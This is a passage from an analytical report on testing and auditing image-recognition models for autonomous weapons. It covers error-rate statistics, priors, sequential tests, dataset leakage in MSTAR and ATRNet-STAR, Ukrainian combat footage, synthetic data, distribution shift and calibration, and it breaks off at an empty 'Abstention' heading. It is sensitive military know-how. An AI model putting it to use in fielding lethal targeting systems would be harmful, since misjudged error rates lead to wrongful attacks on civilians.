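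Proving that a machine is slightly better than people is much harder. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if their true death rate were 20 per cent below the human rate, the cars would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference. By the same formula, if trained people mislabel 1 non-target in 1,000 and the system makes 20 per cent fewer of these errors, evaluators need about 124,000 independent tests to have the same chance of showing it. Even this assumes that they know the human rate exactly.

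Testers can run a recognition model on recorded images much faster than real time, which they can't do with a car or an aircraft. Butler and Finelli accept that very low failure rates are testable in principle when a system receives few inputs and testers can run them quickly. For the notional system, though, the main constraint is the supply of independent images rather than computing time. Its mission standard allows about 1 wrong label in 20 million objects, which takes 60 million independent tests to demonstrate. A computer could label 60 million pictures in a few days, but at a correlation of 0.3, each flight provides the equivalent of at most 3.3 independent images, so the pictures would have to come from at least 18 million flights.

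Two recognition systems may be safer than one, but to claim a one-in-a-million error rate from testing alone, evaluators would have to test the pair together. Designers sometimes hope to get by with fewer tests by testing each system separately. If a camera model and an infrared model each mislabel 1 object in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same object only once in a million. About 3,000 tests of each would then seem to establish a rate that would otherwise take 3 million. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can safely assume this independence for software, citing an experiment in which researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard, so a failure by one version makes a failure by another more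 likely. For example, a burnt-out bus with its windows gone might confuse both the camera and the infrared model.

Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines never let operators assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so other protections must provide any further safety needed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but also recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. The nuclear approach is the better model for weapons. A force could assume an error rate for the recognition model that tests can support, such as 1 in 10,000, and keep the weapon away from places where that rate would lead to too many false engagements.

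### What prior knowledge can add

Passing one of these tests at 95 per cent confidence does not mean that a system has a 95 per cent probability of meeting the limit. To calculate that probability, evaluators need Bayesian inference. They start with a prior, which is their estimate before the test of how likely each possible error rate is, and update it with the results.

A prior lets evaluators count evidence from outside the test, such as how well the developer's earlier systems performed. Littlewood and Strigini show that this usually adds less than people expect. If a development method has succeeded on all ten previous projects, an evaluator who started with no opinion about it should expect it to succeed on the next with a probability of 11 in 12. That is encouraging, but far short of what an extremely low error rate requires. They also give an example in which someone concludes, after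 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. The test contributed almost nothing to that conclusion, because the person must already have put the chance at 46 per cent before it began.

A prior can also introduce assumptions that nobody can justify. A full prior gives a probability to every possible error rate, and people often choose its shape for mathematical convenience. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a more careful method called conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only what they can defend, such as "we are 90 per cent sure that the system meets its engineering goal". The method then finds the prior that fits this statement and gives the least favourable result.

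After an error-free test, that worst case is simple. Let *θ* be the initial confidence that the system meets its goal, *g* the error rate set as the goal, and *p* the higher rate that the assessors want to rule out. The worst-case prior puts probability *θ* exactly at *g* and the rest at *p*. After *n* error-free tests, the confidence that the true rate is below *p* is at least

*θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

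Zhao and colleagues set a goal for self-driving cars of a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. If testers start out 90 per cent confident that the cars meet this goal, 69 million miles without a death would be enough to show that the cars are as safe as human drivers, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If testers start out only 10 per cent confident, they would need 476 million miles.

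For the notional system, with a goal of 1 wrong label in a million and a limit of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives about 7,500 error-free tests for an assessor who starts 90 per cent sure that the system meets the goal. An assessor who starts 50 per cent sure needs about 29,700, nearly the same as in the ordinary zero-error test, and one who starts 10 per cent sure needs about 52,000. One who starts 95 per cent sure needs no tests. The saving comes entirely from the initial confidence, so evaluators should demand evidence for that figure just as they would for a test result.

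Such evidence is harder to find for a targeting system than for a car. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in a car could come from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can check these by established methods. The comparable part of the notional weapon is the code that keeps it inside its permitted area. But that code can't distinguish a bus from an armoured carrier, so checking it gives no reason for confidence in the labels.

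Conservative inference also requires a lot of testing after a system fails. Zhao and colleagues found that after a single death, the cars would need 3.9 billion miles to support one claim of a death rate lower than that of human drivers. This is more than three times the distance needed with a common textbook prior. Error-free testing alone, however long, can't support a claim that a system is better than its engineering goal. Assessors would need further evidence for that.

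Salako and Zhao show that if assessors think test results might be correlated, their confidence at first rises as error-free tests accumulate, but can eventually fall. A very long perfect record could mean that the system is excellent, that the tests were all easy in the same way, or that the scorers missed the failures. Before relying on 30,000 clean results, evaluators could check the scoring by running a model with known faults through the same test.

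### Testing until the system passes

The figures in the table hold only if evaluators decide the number of tests before they see any results. Suppose a team plans 29,956 tests to show that a system's error rate is below 1 in 10,000. When an error occurs, the team extends the plan to about 47,400 tests, then to 63,000 after a second error and 77,500 after a third. Each number comes from the table, but a system exactly at the limit now has four chances to pass, and its probability of passing is about 11 per cent instead of 5. If the team could keep extending the test forever, that system would be certain to pass eventually.

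Sequential tests avoid this by planning the repeated checks in advance. Evaluators might decide to look at the results four times and use stricter limits at each look, so that the total chance of passing a bad system stays at 5 per cent. Anytime-valid tests let evaluators check after every result and stop whenever they like.

One such test keeps a running score that starts at 1. The evaluators choose an error rate they hope the system achieves, say 1 in 100,000. Each error-free result raises the score very slightly, multiplying it by 0.99999/0.9999, and each error divides it by 10. The system passes if the score reaches 20. If the true error rate is 1 in 10,000 or higher, the score does not grow on average. The chance of it ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the test continues, as it is for a gambler who starts a fair game with 1 coin.

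This flexibility requires some extra testing. The system needs about 33,300 error-free results to pass, compared with 29,956 in the fixed test, and each error raises the requirement by about 25,600. The extra testing may be worthwhile for an expensive programme of flights, because evaluators can respond to early results without making the final figure meaningless.

Neither kind of test corrects for retraining on the test data. Suppose a model mislabels 30 of 30,000 test images. Engineers add those 30 images to the training data, retrain the model and repeat the test, and it makes no errors. The result appears to support an error rate below 1 in 10,000, but the model may have learned only those 30 images. The tractors and lorries in them are a small sample of the objects that can confuse it, so its error rate on new images could still be close to 1 in 1,000.

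The test set can lose its value even if no test image enters the training data. If engineers try 14 versions of a model whose true error rates are all exactly at the limit, and their test results are unrelated, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass by luck. Evaluators can prevent this by keeping the final test images away from the developers, testing one chosen version, and collecting new images if it fails. This is expensive, so developers have a reason to find their mistakes on a separate set of images before the final test.

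### Reliability growth curves

Programmes that repeatedly test and repair a system often plot its failure rate over time. A reliability growth model fits a curve to these results to estimate how reliable the latest version is, or how much more testing it needs to reach a target. The Department of Defense includes performance growth curves among its methods for evaluating autonomous systems.

Reliability usually improves more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. Reliability had improved less than fourfold, while total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. This happens because frequent faults appear first and engineers remove them early. The remaining faults are rarer, so each takes longer to find and fixing it improves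 reliability less.

Extending a curve far beyond the data is risky. Butler and Finelli considered a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as its programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet a typical aircraft requirement after they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

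Growth models also assume that the test cases resemble actual use, and most assume that every repair works. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make software much less reliable, and that apparently the only way to rule this out is to run the repaired version for a long time without failures. The assumption that repairs work is even weaker for a learned model. A programmer can correct one faulty line and leave the others alone, but retraining can change any of the model's parameters, so teaching it to recognise a harvester may alter how it labels ambulances.

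A growth curve can still help a programme estimate when a system will be ready for its final test, or notice that further training is no longer reducing errors. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues think the trend in how often human drivers have to take over from self-driving cars is valuable for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety decisions.

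## Checking what the training and test data contain

A perfect score on 30,000 independent images supports a claim of a low error rate only if the images resemble what the weapon will be used on, their labels are correct, and the model did not train on near copies of them. To check this, evaluators need to audit both the training data and the test data. A gap in the training data suggests where the model may fail, and if the test data has the same gap, the test will not reveal that failure. The Department of Defense writes in its testing guidebook that data problems "abound", and lists realism, availability, security and adequacy among them.

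### Where the images came from

An auditor needs a record of which sensor took each image, when, where and on which flight it was taken, who labelled it, and how it has been processed since. The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data*, guidance for engineers who have to justify trust in a learned model, treats accuracy as depending on the labels, the sensor, and the software that collected and prepared the data. For example, a program that shrinks infrared images could blur away the difference between a bus and an armoured carrier even if every label were correct.

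Even the number of images needs checking. The paper that introduced ATRNet-STAR, a large public set of radar images of vehicles, reports 194,324 images. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) points out that this total counts every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, and that the public release contains 97,375 distinct images. An engineer who trained a model on one version of an image and tested it on the other would learn almost nothing about how the model handles new vehicles.

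### Who labelled them, and how often labels are wrong

Staged images tend to have more accurate labels than combat footage, although their scenes tend to be less realistic. The people who stage the images know which vehicles they photographed because they parked them there. Labellers of combat footage have to identify a vehicle from the picture, and it may have burned or driven away before anyone could inspect it.

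Wrong labels limit how low an error rate a test can measure. Suppose 1 in 200 of the 30,000 images labelled as non-targets shows an armoured vehicle. A perfect model would classify those 150 images as targets, and the evaluators would count 150 false positives. They could not confirm a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, because the labels are wrong 50 times as often.

The usual remedy is to recheck every image on which the model and the label disagree. This removes the 150 false alarms but misses the images on which both are wrong. If labellers often mistook one model of bus for an armoured carrier, the model may have learned the same mistake from them, and the test then counts a false positive as a correct detection. Automation bias makes such shared errors more likely when software proposes the labels and people only correct them. Evaluators should therefore also have a random sample of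 all labels rechecked by people who can't see the originals. By the rule of three, about 3,000 rechecked labels without an error would support a label error rate below 1 in 1,000.

A widely used dataset can still be badly labelled. VentureBeat's *Popular autonomous vehicle data set contains critical flaws* is about Udacity Dataset 2, a public set of driving images that thousands of students used in a course on self-driving cars.

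Missing labels are harder to notice than wrong ones. If labellers outline only military vehicles, civilian lorries become part of the background. Without a count of the lorries that the model correctly ignored, testers can't calculate its false-positive rate for lorries.

### Near copies in the test set

Engineers often divide one collection of images at random into training and test sets. Shaya warns against this for radar images, because images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical. Suppose the images come in groups of five near copies, and engineers put 30 per cent of all images in the test set. A test image has no near copy in the training set only if the other four images in its group are also in the test set. The chance of that is 0.3⁴, or under 1 per cent, so the model has trained on a near copy of more than 99 per cent of its test images. Engineers call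 this leakage, and it makes a model that has memorised its training images appear able to recognise new ones.

The remedy for overlap between training and test data is to assign each group of related images entirely to one set or the other. The minimum is to keep all images from a flight together, and a stricter split also keeps together all images of the same vehicle, place or date. An auditor can also find the most similar training image for every test image and inspect the closest pairs, though this may miss a vehicle photographed from the front for training and from behind for testing.

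For this reason, Shaya refused to make new random splits, but his experiments use the standard split of ATRNet-STAR, which is itself a random 70/30 split. Scores on it are therefore probably somewhat too high.

### What a learning curve shows

A learning curve plots a model's error on new images against the number of images it trained on. The error usually falls in a regular way, roughly as

error = *c* + *an*^(−*b*),

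where *n* is the number of training images, *a* sets the scale, *b* sets how fast the error falls, and *c* is a floor that more images of the same kind will not lower. If *a* is 1, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.01, then 10,000 images give an error of 2 per cent, 40,000 give 1.5 per cent and a million give 1.1 per cent. Halving the part above the floor takes four times as many images. If *b* were 0.25, it would take 16 times as many.

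Developers use such curves to decide whether further collection is worth the money. A flat curve means that more of the same data will hardly help, but it does not show why. The camera may be too coarse to distinguish two vehicles, or the model may be too simple. If 1 per cent of the test labels are wrong, the curve will flatten near 1 per cent error even for a perfect model.

The data may also cover too narrow a range of scenes. In one of Shaya's experiments, a network trained on ATRNet-STAR images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, correctly identified 96.8 per cent of vehicles in held-out images from those scenes, but only 22.8 per cent in images from a factory, a town and woodland. A developer who plotted a learning curve using only held-out images from the two simple scenes would have thought the work nearly finished.

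Separate learning curves for each season, place and type of vehicle are more informative than an average curve, which can be flat while the model still has too few ambulances to learn from. The horizontal axis should count flights or individual vehicles instead of frames. Developers can also add a small batch of training images from a new place. If the error there drops sharply, the earlier curve was flat because the data lacked variety.

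### Coverage and combinations of conditions

The simplest measure of coverage is a table that counts images for each condition in the operating envelope. Every condition can have a high count while important combinations are missing. For example, a set might include many winter images and many woodland images but none of woodland in winter.

Suppose the envelope has four seasons, five kinds of terrain, three times of day and four kinds of weather, and the data should include ten types of vehicle. That makes 2,400 combinations. Testers of ordinary software often settle for covering every pair of values, such as "winter and woodland" or "bus and fog", because many faults depend on only one or two settings. There are 255 such pairs in this example. Each image covers ten of them, and 50 well-chosen images could cover them all. The developer could then report 100 per cent pair coverage even though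 the data lacked about 98 per cent of the 2,400 combinations.

Counting larger combinations helps, but a combination is marked as covered even if the data contain only one image of it, which is far too few to show a low error rate for that combination.

A coverage table also omits any factor that nobody thought to list, such as mud, and it can hide a link between factors. Only 11 of the 40 vehicle types in ATRNet-STAR appear in its woodland images. A model that recognises woodland can therefore exclude 29 types without using any information about the vehicle itself. Auditors can look for such links by counting how often each vehicle type appears in each kind of scene.

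### MSTAR and the background

The best-studied example of such a link is in MSTAR, a public image set that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes as an aircraft moves. They show ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer.

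In the standard MSTAR test, a model is trained on images the radar took looking down at 17 degrees and tested on images taken at 15 degrees. Shaya used 3,671 images for training and 3,203 for testing, and his network identified the vehicle correctly in 99.1 per cent of the test images. The test is easy because a change of two degrees barely alters the picture. Models generally score lower on MSTAR's harder tests, known as extended operating conditions, in which the angle changes more or the vehicle is a different variant of the same type.

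Shaya then removed the vehicles by blacking out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 pixel image, which left only a thin frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 10 per cent. He repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, which has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes.

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
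|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

Shaya cites studies from 2004 and 2005 which found that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting ground that the training and test images shared. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much each region of the image contributes to recognition. They attribute the reliance on the ground partly to the data, because the texture of the ground and the brightness of the vehicle relative to it are similar in the training and test images. The ground also differs from one type of vehicle to another, and the details of the collection that might explain why are not public.

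The second column of the table shows that the background contains useful clues, but not that a network trained on whole images relies on them. An earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya describes, tested this more directly. When they blacked out the ground in the test images, the accuracy of a network trained on whole MSTAR images fell from 98 to 33 per cent. Part of that fall may have occurred because the network had not been trained on blacked-out images. Shaya avoided this problem by using the same masks in training and testing.

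The evidence for training on the vehicle alone is mixed. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, found that it clearly improved recognition on MSTAR. In Shaya's work, it was slightly worse than training on whole images in the standard test, but raised accuracy in new scenes by 8 percentage points. That brought accuracy to only 30.8 per cent, so the background accounts for only part of the failure. Shaya's "vehicle only" images also kept some ground, because the visible area was 80 by 80 pixels and the typical vehicle filled a box of only 45 by 45.

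SARATR-X, which its developers first trained on about 180,000 radar images, matched the ordinary network on the standard MSTAR test. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2 per cent, about 6 points higher than the ordinary network, so it relied more heavily on the background. The standard score alone would not have shown this. Evaluators should ask developers for scores with the vehicle removed and with only the vehicle visible, which require two extra training runs.

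### Missing angles and missing vehicles

Shaya also measured how accurate networks are when the training set lacks a viewing angle. He trained each network on 230 images of every vehicle type, however many angles those images covered, and tested it at angles it had not trained on. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the same 230 images over more angles did not help. More angles might help if the developer also had more images, but Shaya did not test this.

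Armed forces are likely to have a patchier collection, with images of most vehicles from most angles but of a few from only one. To imitate this, Shaya trained networks on images taken at 15 and 60 degrees but left out the 60-degree images of ten vehicle types. The networks then identified those ten types correctly in only 9 per cent of 60-degree images, compared with 22 per cent when the training data contained no 60-degree images at all. They misidentified almost 90 per cent of the 60-degree images of those ten types as one of the 30 types that the training data did show at that angle. The networks had apparently learned to associate the steep view with those 30 types.

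These percentages are not false-engagement rates, because they count any confusion between 40 civilian types, and mistaking one saloon car for another would not matter for the notional weapon. The mechanism behind these confusions would still matter, because a model trained on images of enemy carriers from every angle but of local buses only from the side might label a bus seen from above as a carrier. Adding missing views of carriers without doing the same for buses could make this worse.

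As a simple safeguard, Shaya suggests that the system compare its known viewing angle with that of the nearest training image of each candidate vehicle, and refer the case to an analyst when the gap is large. A weapon without an operator would have to hold its fire instead.

### Why data are scarce where they matter most

The images an evaluator needs most are often the hardest to collect. An army can photograph its own tanks from every side in any season, but it may have only distant or secret pictures of an enemy's newest vehicles. Damaged vehicles vary too much for a few examples to represent them, and crews disguise their vehicles to avoid recognition. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that recognition models need continuous updates from the field as adversaries change how they hide.

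Civilian vehicles are easy to photograph, but militaries have less reason to collect images of them because they usually fly drones to look for the enemy. Yet the false-positive rate depends on these images. Civilian vehicles are also more varied than tanks, and a model may have to distinguish a few dozen types of armoured vehicle from every tractor, bus and home-built trailer in a region.

In *Known Unknowns*, a study published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) argues that war zones are too harsh, changeable and hostile for developers to collect all the data they need. He concludes that autonomous systems can't always be expected to perform as well in use as they did in testing. He calls the resulting failures known unknowns, because people can be sure that some will happen but can't say which. In UNIDIR's announcement of the study,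 he describes the ways autonomous systems fail as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

Some of these failures can be foreseen. Researchers had reported the MSTAR background problem more than 15 years earlier, and anyone can find it by blacking out the vehicles in the images. An audit can reveal some failures in advance, so commanders can keep the weapon out of the conditions that cause them. But Holland Michel is right that the rest are unforeseeable, because an auditor can't list the objects that nobody thought to photograph.

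### Ukraine's battlefield footage

Ukraine has an unusually large supply of real combat images from the drones it has flown since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In March 2026 it opened this material to its allies for training drone software, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, put the archive at more than two million hours of footage in June, with over five terabytes added each day.

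The labelled part is much smaller. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes 5 million labelled frames on a platform called Avengers Labs, most of them from DELTA, the country's battle-management system. At 30 frames per second, two million hours of video would contain 216 billion frames. If the labelled frames come from that video, people have labelled about one frame in 43,000.

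The frames come from "tens of thousands" of combat flights, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, so they are far more varied than 5 million frames from a few long videos would be. If there were 50,000 flights with 100 frames each, and the correlation between errors within a flight were 0.3, a test on all the frames would be about as informative as a test on 160,000 independent images. That would be a very large test set for the field, but developers could not also use those frames for training.

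The dataset's contents matter more than its size. The Ukrainian ministry's public list of targets consists of tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones, and has no category for civilian vehicles. The frames may still show many civilian vehicles, but an evaluator would need to know whether anyone labelled them. The way the footage was collected probably left other gaps. Many civilians have left the front line where the drones fly, so the footage probably shows few of them. A tank hidden well enough that both the operator and the labellers missed it is not labelled as a tank in the data.

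Public performance figures are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The Ukrainian ministry reports that its software detects 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The 70 per cent can only be a share of the targets that somebody eventually found. Charter 97's *Украина открыла Западу пять миллионов кадров с фронта для создания ИИ-оружия* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a *New York Times* report, adds that false positives are reportedly below 5 per cent. If this means 5 per cent of non-targets, a drone over the district with 20 targets among 20,000 objects would wrongly label up to about 1,000 of them. If it means 5 per cent of alerts, up to about one alert in 20 would be wrong. The summary also says that operators can pick categories such as "tanks" or "trucks at night" from a menu, but a picture taken at night often doesn't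 show whether a truck is military.

Outsiders can check the data only in limited ways. Britain agreed in August 2026 to join the platform, and its defence ministry has invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for it. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that the companies must work inside a secure system and can't download the data, which Ukraine anonymises and releases after a delay to protect its soldiers. These precautions are sensible, but because of the delay, the data may not include the newest camouflage. An independent evaluator would need permission to inspect individual frames, recheck their labels, and set some flights aside before any company trains on them.

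The data also come from one war. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, so labelling a tank as a T-72 does not show which side it belongs to. A British force elsewhere would meet different lorries, buildings and farm machinery, and would need its own test images from there even if it trained on the Ukrainian ones.

### What synthetic images add

Developers can fill some gaps with synthetic images, which they render from three-dimensional models of vehicles, assemble from real photographs or produce with a generative model. The labels can be exact because the software records what it puts in each image. Developers can also choose the angle, light and background, so they can show every vehicle on every kind of ground and break accidental links between vehicles and backgrounds like the one in MSTAR.

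Synthetic images contain only what their makers already knew or assumed. A rendering of an enemy vehicle is no more accurate than the drawings it is based on, and a generative model trained without examples of a certain kind of improvised armour cannot be relied on to depict it correctly. Shaya suggests using simulated radar images to fill in missing angles, but cautions that they still differ from measured ones and would need separate checks.

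That difference can mislead the model. Suppose a developer has thousands of real images of armoured carriers but none of a local type of ambulance, and renders 5,000 images of the ambulance. The model can then separate the two perfectly by whether an image looks rendered. It might label a real ambulance as a carrier, because in training every real image of a vehicle that shape was a carrier. Rendering both vehicles in the same way reduces the risk.

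The best way to check whether synthetic images help is to train one model with them and another without them, then compare the two on real images that neither has used. If the first makes fewer errors, the synthetic images helped, even if they look artificial. This comparison isn't possible for an ambulance that nobody has photographed, because there are no real images of it. Synthetic test images can't replace real ones, because a model that made no errors on a million renderings would have shown a low error rate only on renderings. Either someone has to photograph real ambulances of this kind, or the operating envelope has to exclude the places where they drive.

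## Judging performance when conditions change

Even test data that fit the operating envelope describe only the time and place they came from. Commanders will use the weapon later, and often elsewhere. A distribution shift is any difference between the test data and the data the system receives in use. After a shift, an evaluator has to judge how far the old results still hold, usually without knowing the correct labels for the new images.

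### Three kinds of shift

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) classifies shifts by what changes and what stays the same. Let *x* be an image and *y* its correct label.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of images, *p*(*x*), changes, while *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. For example, snow changes how a tank looks, but the correct label is still "tank". A blurred lens or a new camera angle can have the same effect.

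In a label shift, some classes become more or less common, so *p*(*y*) changes, but each class looks the same as before. At harvest time, for example, combine harvesters and tractors fill roads that carried mostly cars in spring. Hodge and colleagues also treat the arrival of a new class, such as a type of vehicle absent from the training data, as a label shift.

In a concept shift, *p*(*x*) stays the same but *p*(*y*|*x*) changes, so the same appearance needs a different label. If a force captures enemy armoured carriers and starts to drive them, a picture that showed a target last month now shows a friendly vehicle. Testing on more pictures can't reveal this, because the pictures look the same. The force has to learn about the change some other way and revise the rules the weapon operates under.

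Real conditions often change in more than one way at once. Winter brings snow and also takes tractors off the roads. The distinction is still useful because every statistical remedy depends on something having stayed the same, and an evaluator needs to know what that is.

### The same model in two places

Suppose the notional system wrongly labels 0.005 per cent of cars as armoured vehicles, and 0.055 per cent of heavy farm and building vehicles. In the test set, 90 per cent of the non-targets are cars and 10 per cent are heavy vehicles. The false-positive rate is

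0.9 × 0.005% + 0.1 × 0.055% = 0.01%,

or 1 in 10,000. A commander then sends the weapon to a district where 60 per cent of the non-targets are heavy vehicles. The rate there is

0.4 × 0.005% + 0.6 × 0.055% = 0.035%.

The same model now mistakes about one in 2,900 non-targets for a target, 3.5 times the earlier rate, although the vehicles look no different. If the district holds 20,000 objects and 20 of them are targets, the system wrongly labels about 7 objects as targets instead of 2. If it still finds 19 of the real targets, the share of its target labels that are correct falls from roughly 90 per cent to 73 per cent.

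An evaluator could have predicted this from separate rates for cars and heavy vehicles, together with the share of heavy vehicles in the new district, but not from the overall rate alone.

### Two early military cases

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile with a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant, then several missiles with a different sensor that pointed almost straight down. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence was 90 per cent, and he blamed the training data.

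The report doesn't give the number of images or define accuracy. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at the same time, so readers can't tell which change lowered accuracy. But a sharp drop at a new angle is consistent with Shaya's later radar experiments.

The best-known figures for Maven, the Pentagon's recognition software, come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, which relayed the figures, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in adverse conditions such as bad weather.

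Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book about the project in 2026, gave more detail in an interview with The Wire China. Once the algorithms were good enough in the desert, the military tried them in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. Accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or handle tanks that had lost their turrets, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The scores began to recover after the team collected new satellite images and the suppliers retrained the algorithms, but that took time.

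Not all of Maven's errors came from a change of place. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) notes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong during its early use in Somalia. The comparison with human analysts is also uncertain. Manson says the team struggled to measure accuracy partly because it had no human baseline.

These figures are now old. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) describes dramatic improvement in the wider system since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no newer accuracy figure for recognition. Manson reports that the military has collected an enormous amount of imagery of Chinese vessels since 2023, but that accuracy on them is still lower than anyone would want. The two cases are good evidence that a change of place or viewpoint can ruin a recognition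 model's accuracy, but weak evidence about current models. Without a false-positive rate, they also can't show how many wrongful attacks such a model would cause.

### Reweighting old results

The calculation for the two districts is a simple form of reweighting. Evaluators weight each test image by how common such images are in the new place, divided by how common they were in the test. In the example, each car gets a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and each heavy vehicle gets 0.6/0.1, or 6. If the weights are right and the same image would have the same correct label in both places, the weighted error rate is a fair estimate of the error rate in the new place.

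This can work well in civilian use. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) used results from one period of road tests to estimate a self-driving system's performance in two later periods. After reweighting, the estimates differed from the true values by 0.96 and 0.50 per cent. The changes it found in such road tests included more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in and temporary roadworks. These are ordinary events that could have occurred in earlier drives.

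The old test also supports a weaker claim after reweighting. An error-free test on 29,956 non-targets supports an error rate below 1 in 10,000, but only about 3,000 of those non-targets were heavy vehicles. Since each heavy vehicle now counts six times, the test supports only a rate below about 1 in 1,700 in the new district. In general, the error rate that an error-free test can rule out rises by a factor equal to the largest weight. If the test set had contained no heavy vehicles, that weight would be infinite and reweighting would be impossible.

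In war, someone has to find out the new mix of vehicles before the weapon arrives. Reconnaissance flights can supply images, but people must label a sample of them because the evaluator doubts the model's own labels. The mix can also change within hours as refugees leave or a convoy of lorries arrives. The vehicles in each category also have to look as they did in the test, and tractors now covered in mud may not.

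### Bounds on the error in a new place

An evaluator who can't estimate the new error rate may still be able to calculate an upper limit for it. If the correct label for any given image stays the same, the new rate can't exceed the old one plus the share of objects that would have to change to turn the old mix into the new. In the example, half of the non-targets would have to change from cars to heavy vehicles, so the limit is 50.01 per cent. The true rate is 0.035 per cent, so the limit is correct but far too high to be useful.

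Researchers have derived tighter bounds by measuring the difference between two places in ways that depend more on the model. But a bound that adds a term for the size of the shift can support a limit of 1 in 10,000 only if that term is smaller than 1 in 10,000, and few changes of season or country are likely to be that small. Such bounds are more useful for ordinary classifiers with error rates of several per cent than for a weapon with a very strict limit.

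### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model assigns 90 per cent confidence to each of 1,000 labels, about 900 of them are correct. A commander who wants the weapon to attack only when the probability of a lawful target exceeds 99 per cent needs a well-calibrated model, because otherwise 99 per cent confidence may not mean 99 per cent probability. The Air Force program was badly calibrated for its new sensor, with 90 per cent confidence but 25 per cent accuracy.

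A system's average confidence can be monitored without correct labels, but it can be a poor guide to the error rate when conditions change. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, tested it on radar at sea, where echoes from the waves change with the weather. They trained eight detectors, each on one of 71 recordings, and tested each on the other 70. The error rate implied by average confidence was off by an average of about 32 percentage points, with low and high error rates weighted equally. It was least accurate where the detectors performed worst, because they often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

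Zang and colleagues propose comparing the detector's outputs with the mix of classes in its training data instead. Their best version was off by 2.2 percentage points when the detector decided whether a target was present, and by 6.2 points when it chose among five classes. But this method relies on the true mix staying close to the one in training. If targets became much more common, even a perfect detector would appear to be failing. The method can also miss errors that cancel out, as Zang and colleagues acknowledge. A system that overlooked 20 tanks and labelled 20 buses as tanks would report the usual number of tanks. An estimate accurate to 2 percentage points could show that a detector has broken down, but it could not check a limit of 1 in 10,000, which is 200 times smaller.

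Engineers can recalibrate a model by adjusting its confidence on labelled examples, but for a new place they need examples from that place, and the model may still be poor. A model that reports 30 per cent confidence and is right 30 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated but usually wrong. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment in which recalibration improved driving systems' confidence estimates in fog, but the systems still located objects less accurately than in clear weather. It adds that thresholds chosen on familiar data do not guarantee any particular miss rate in new conditions.

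### Abstention

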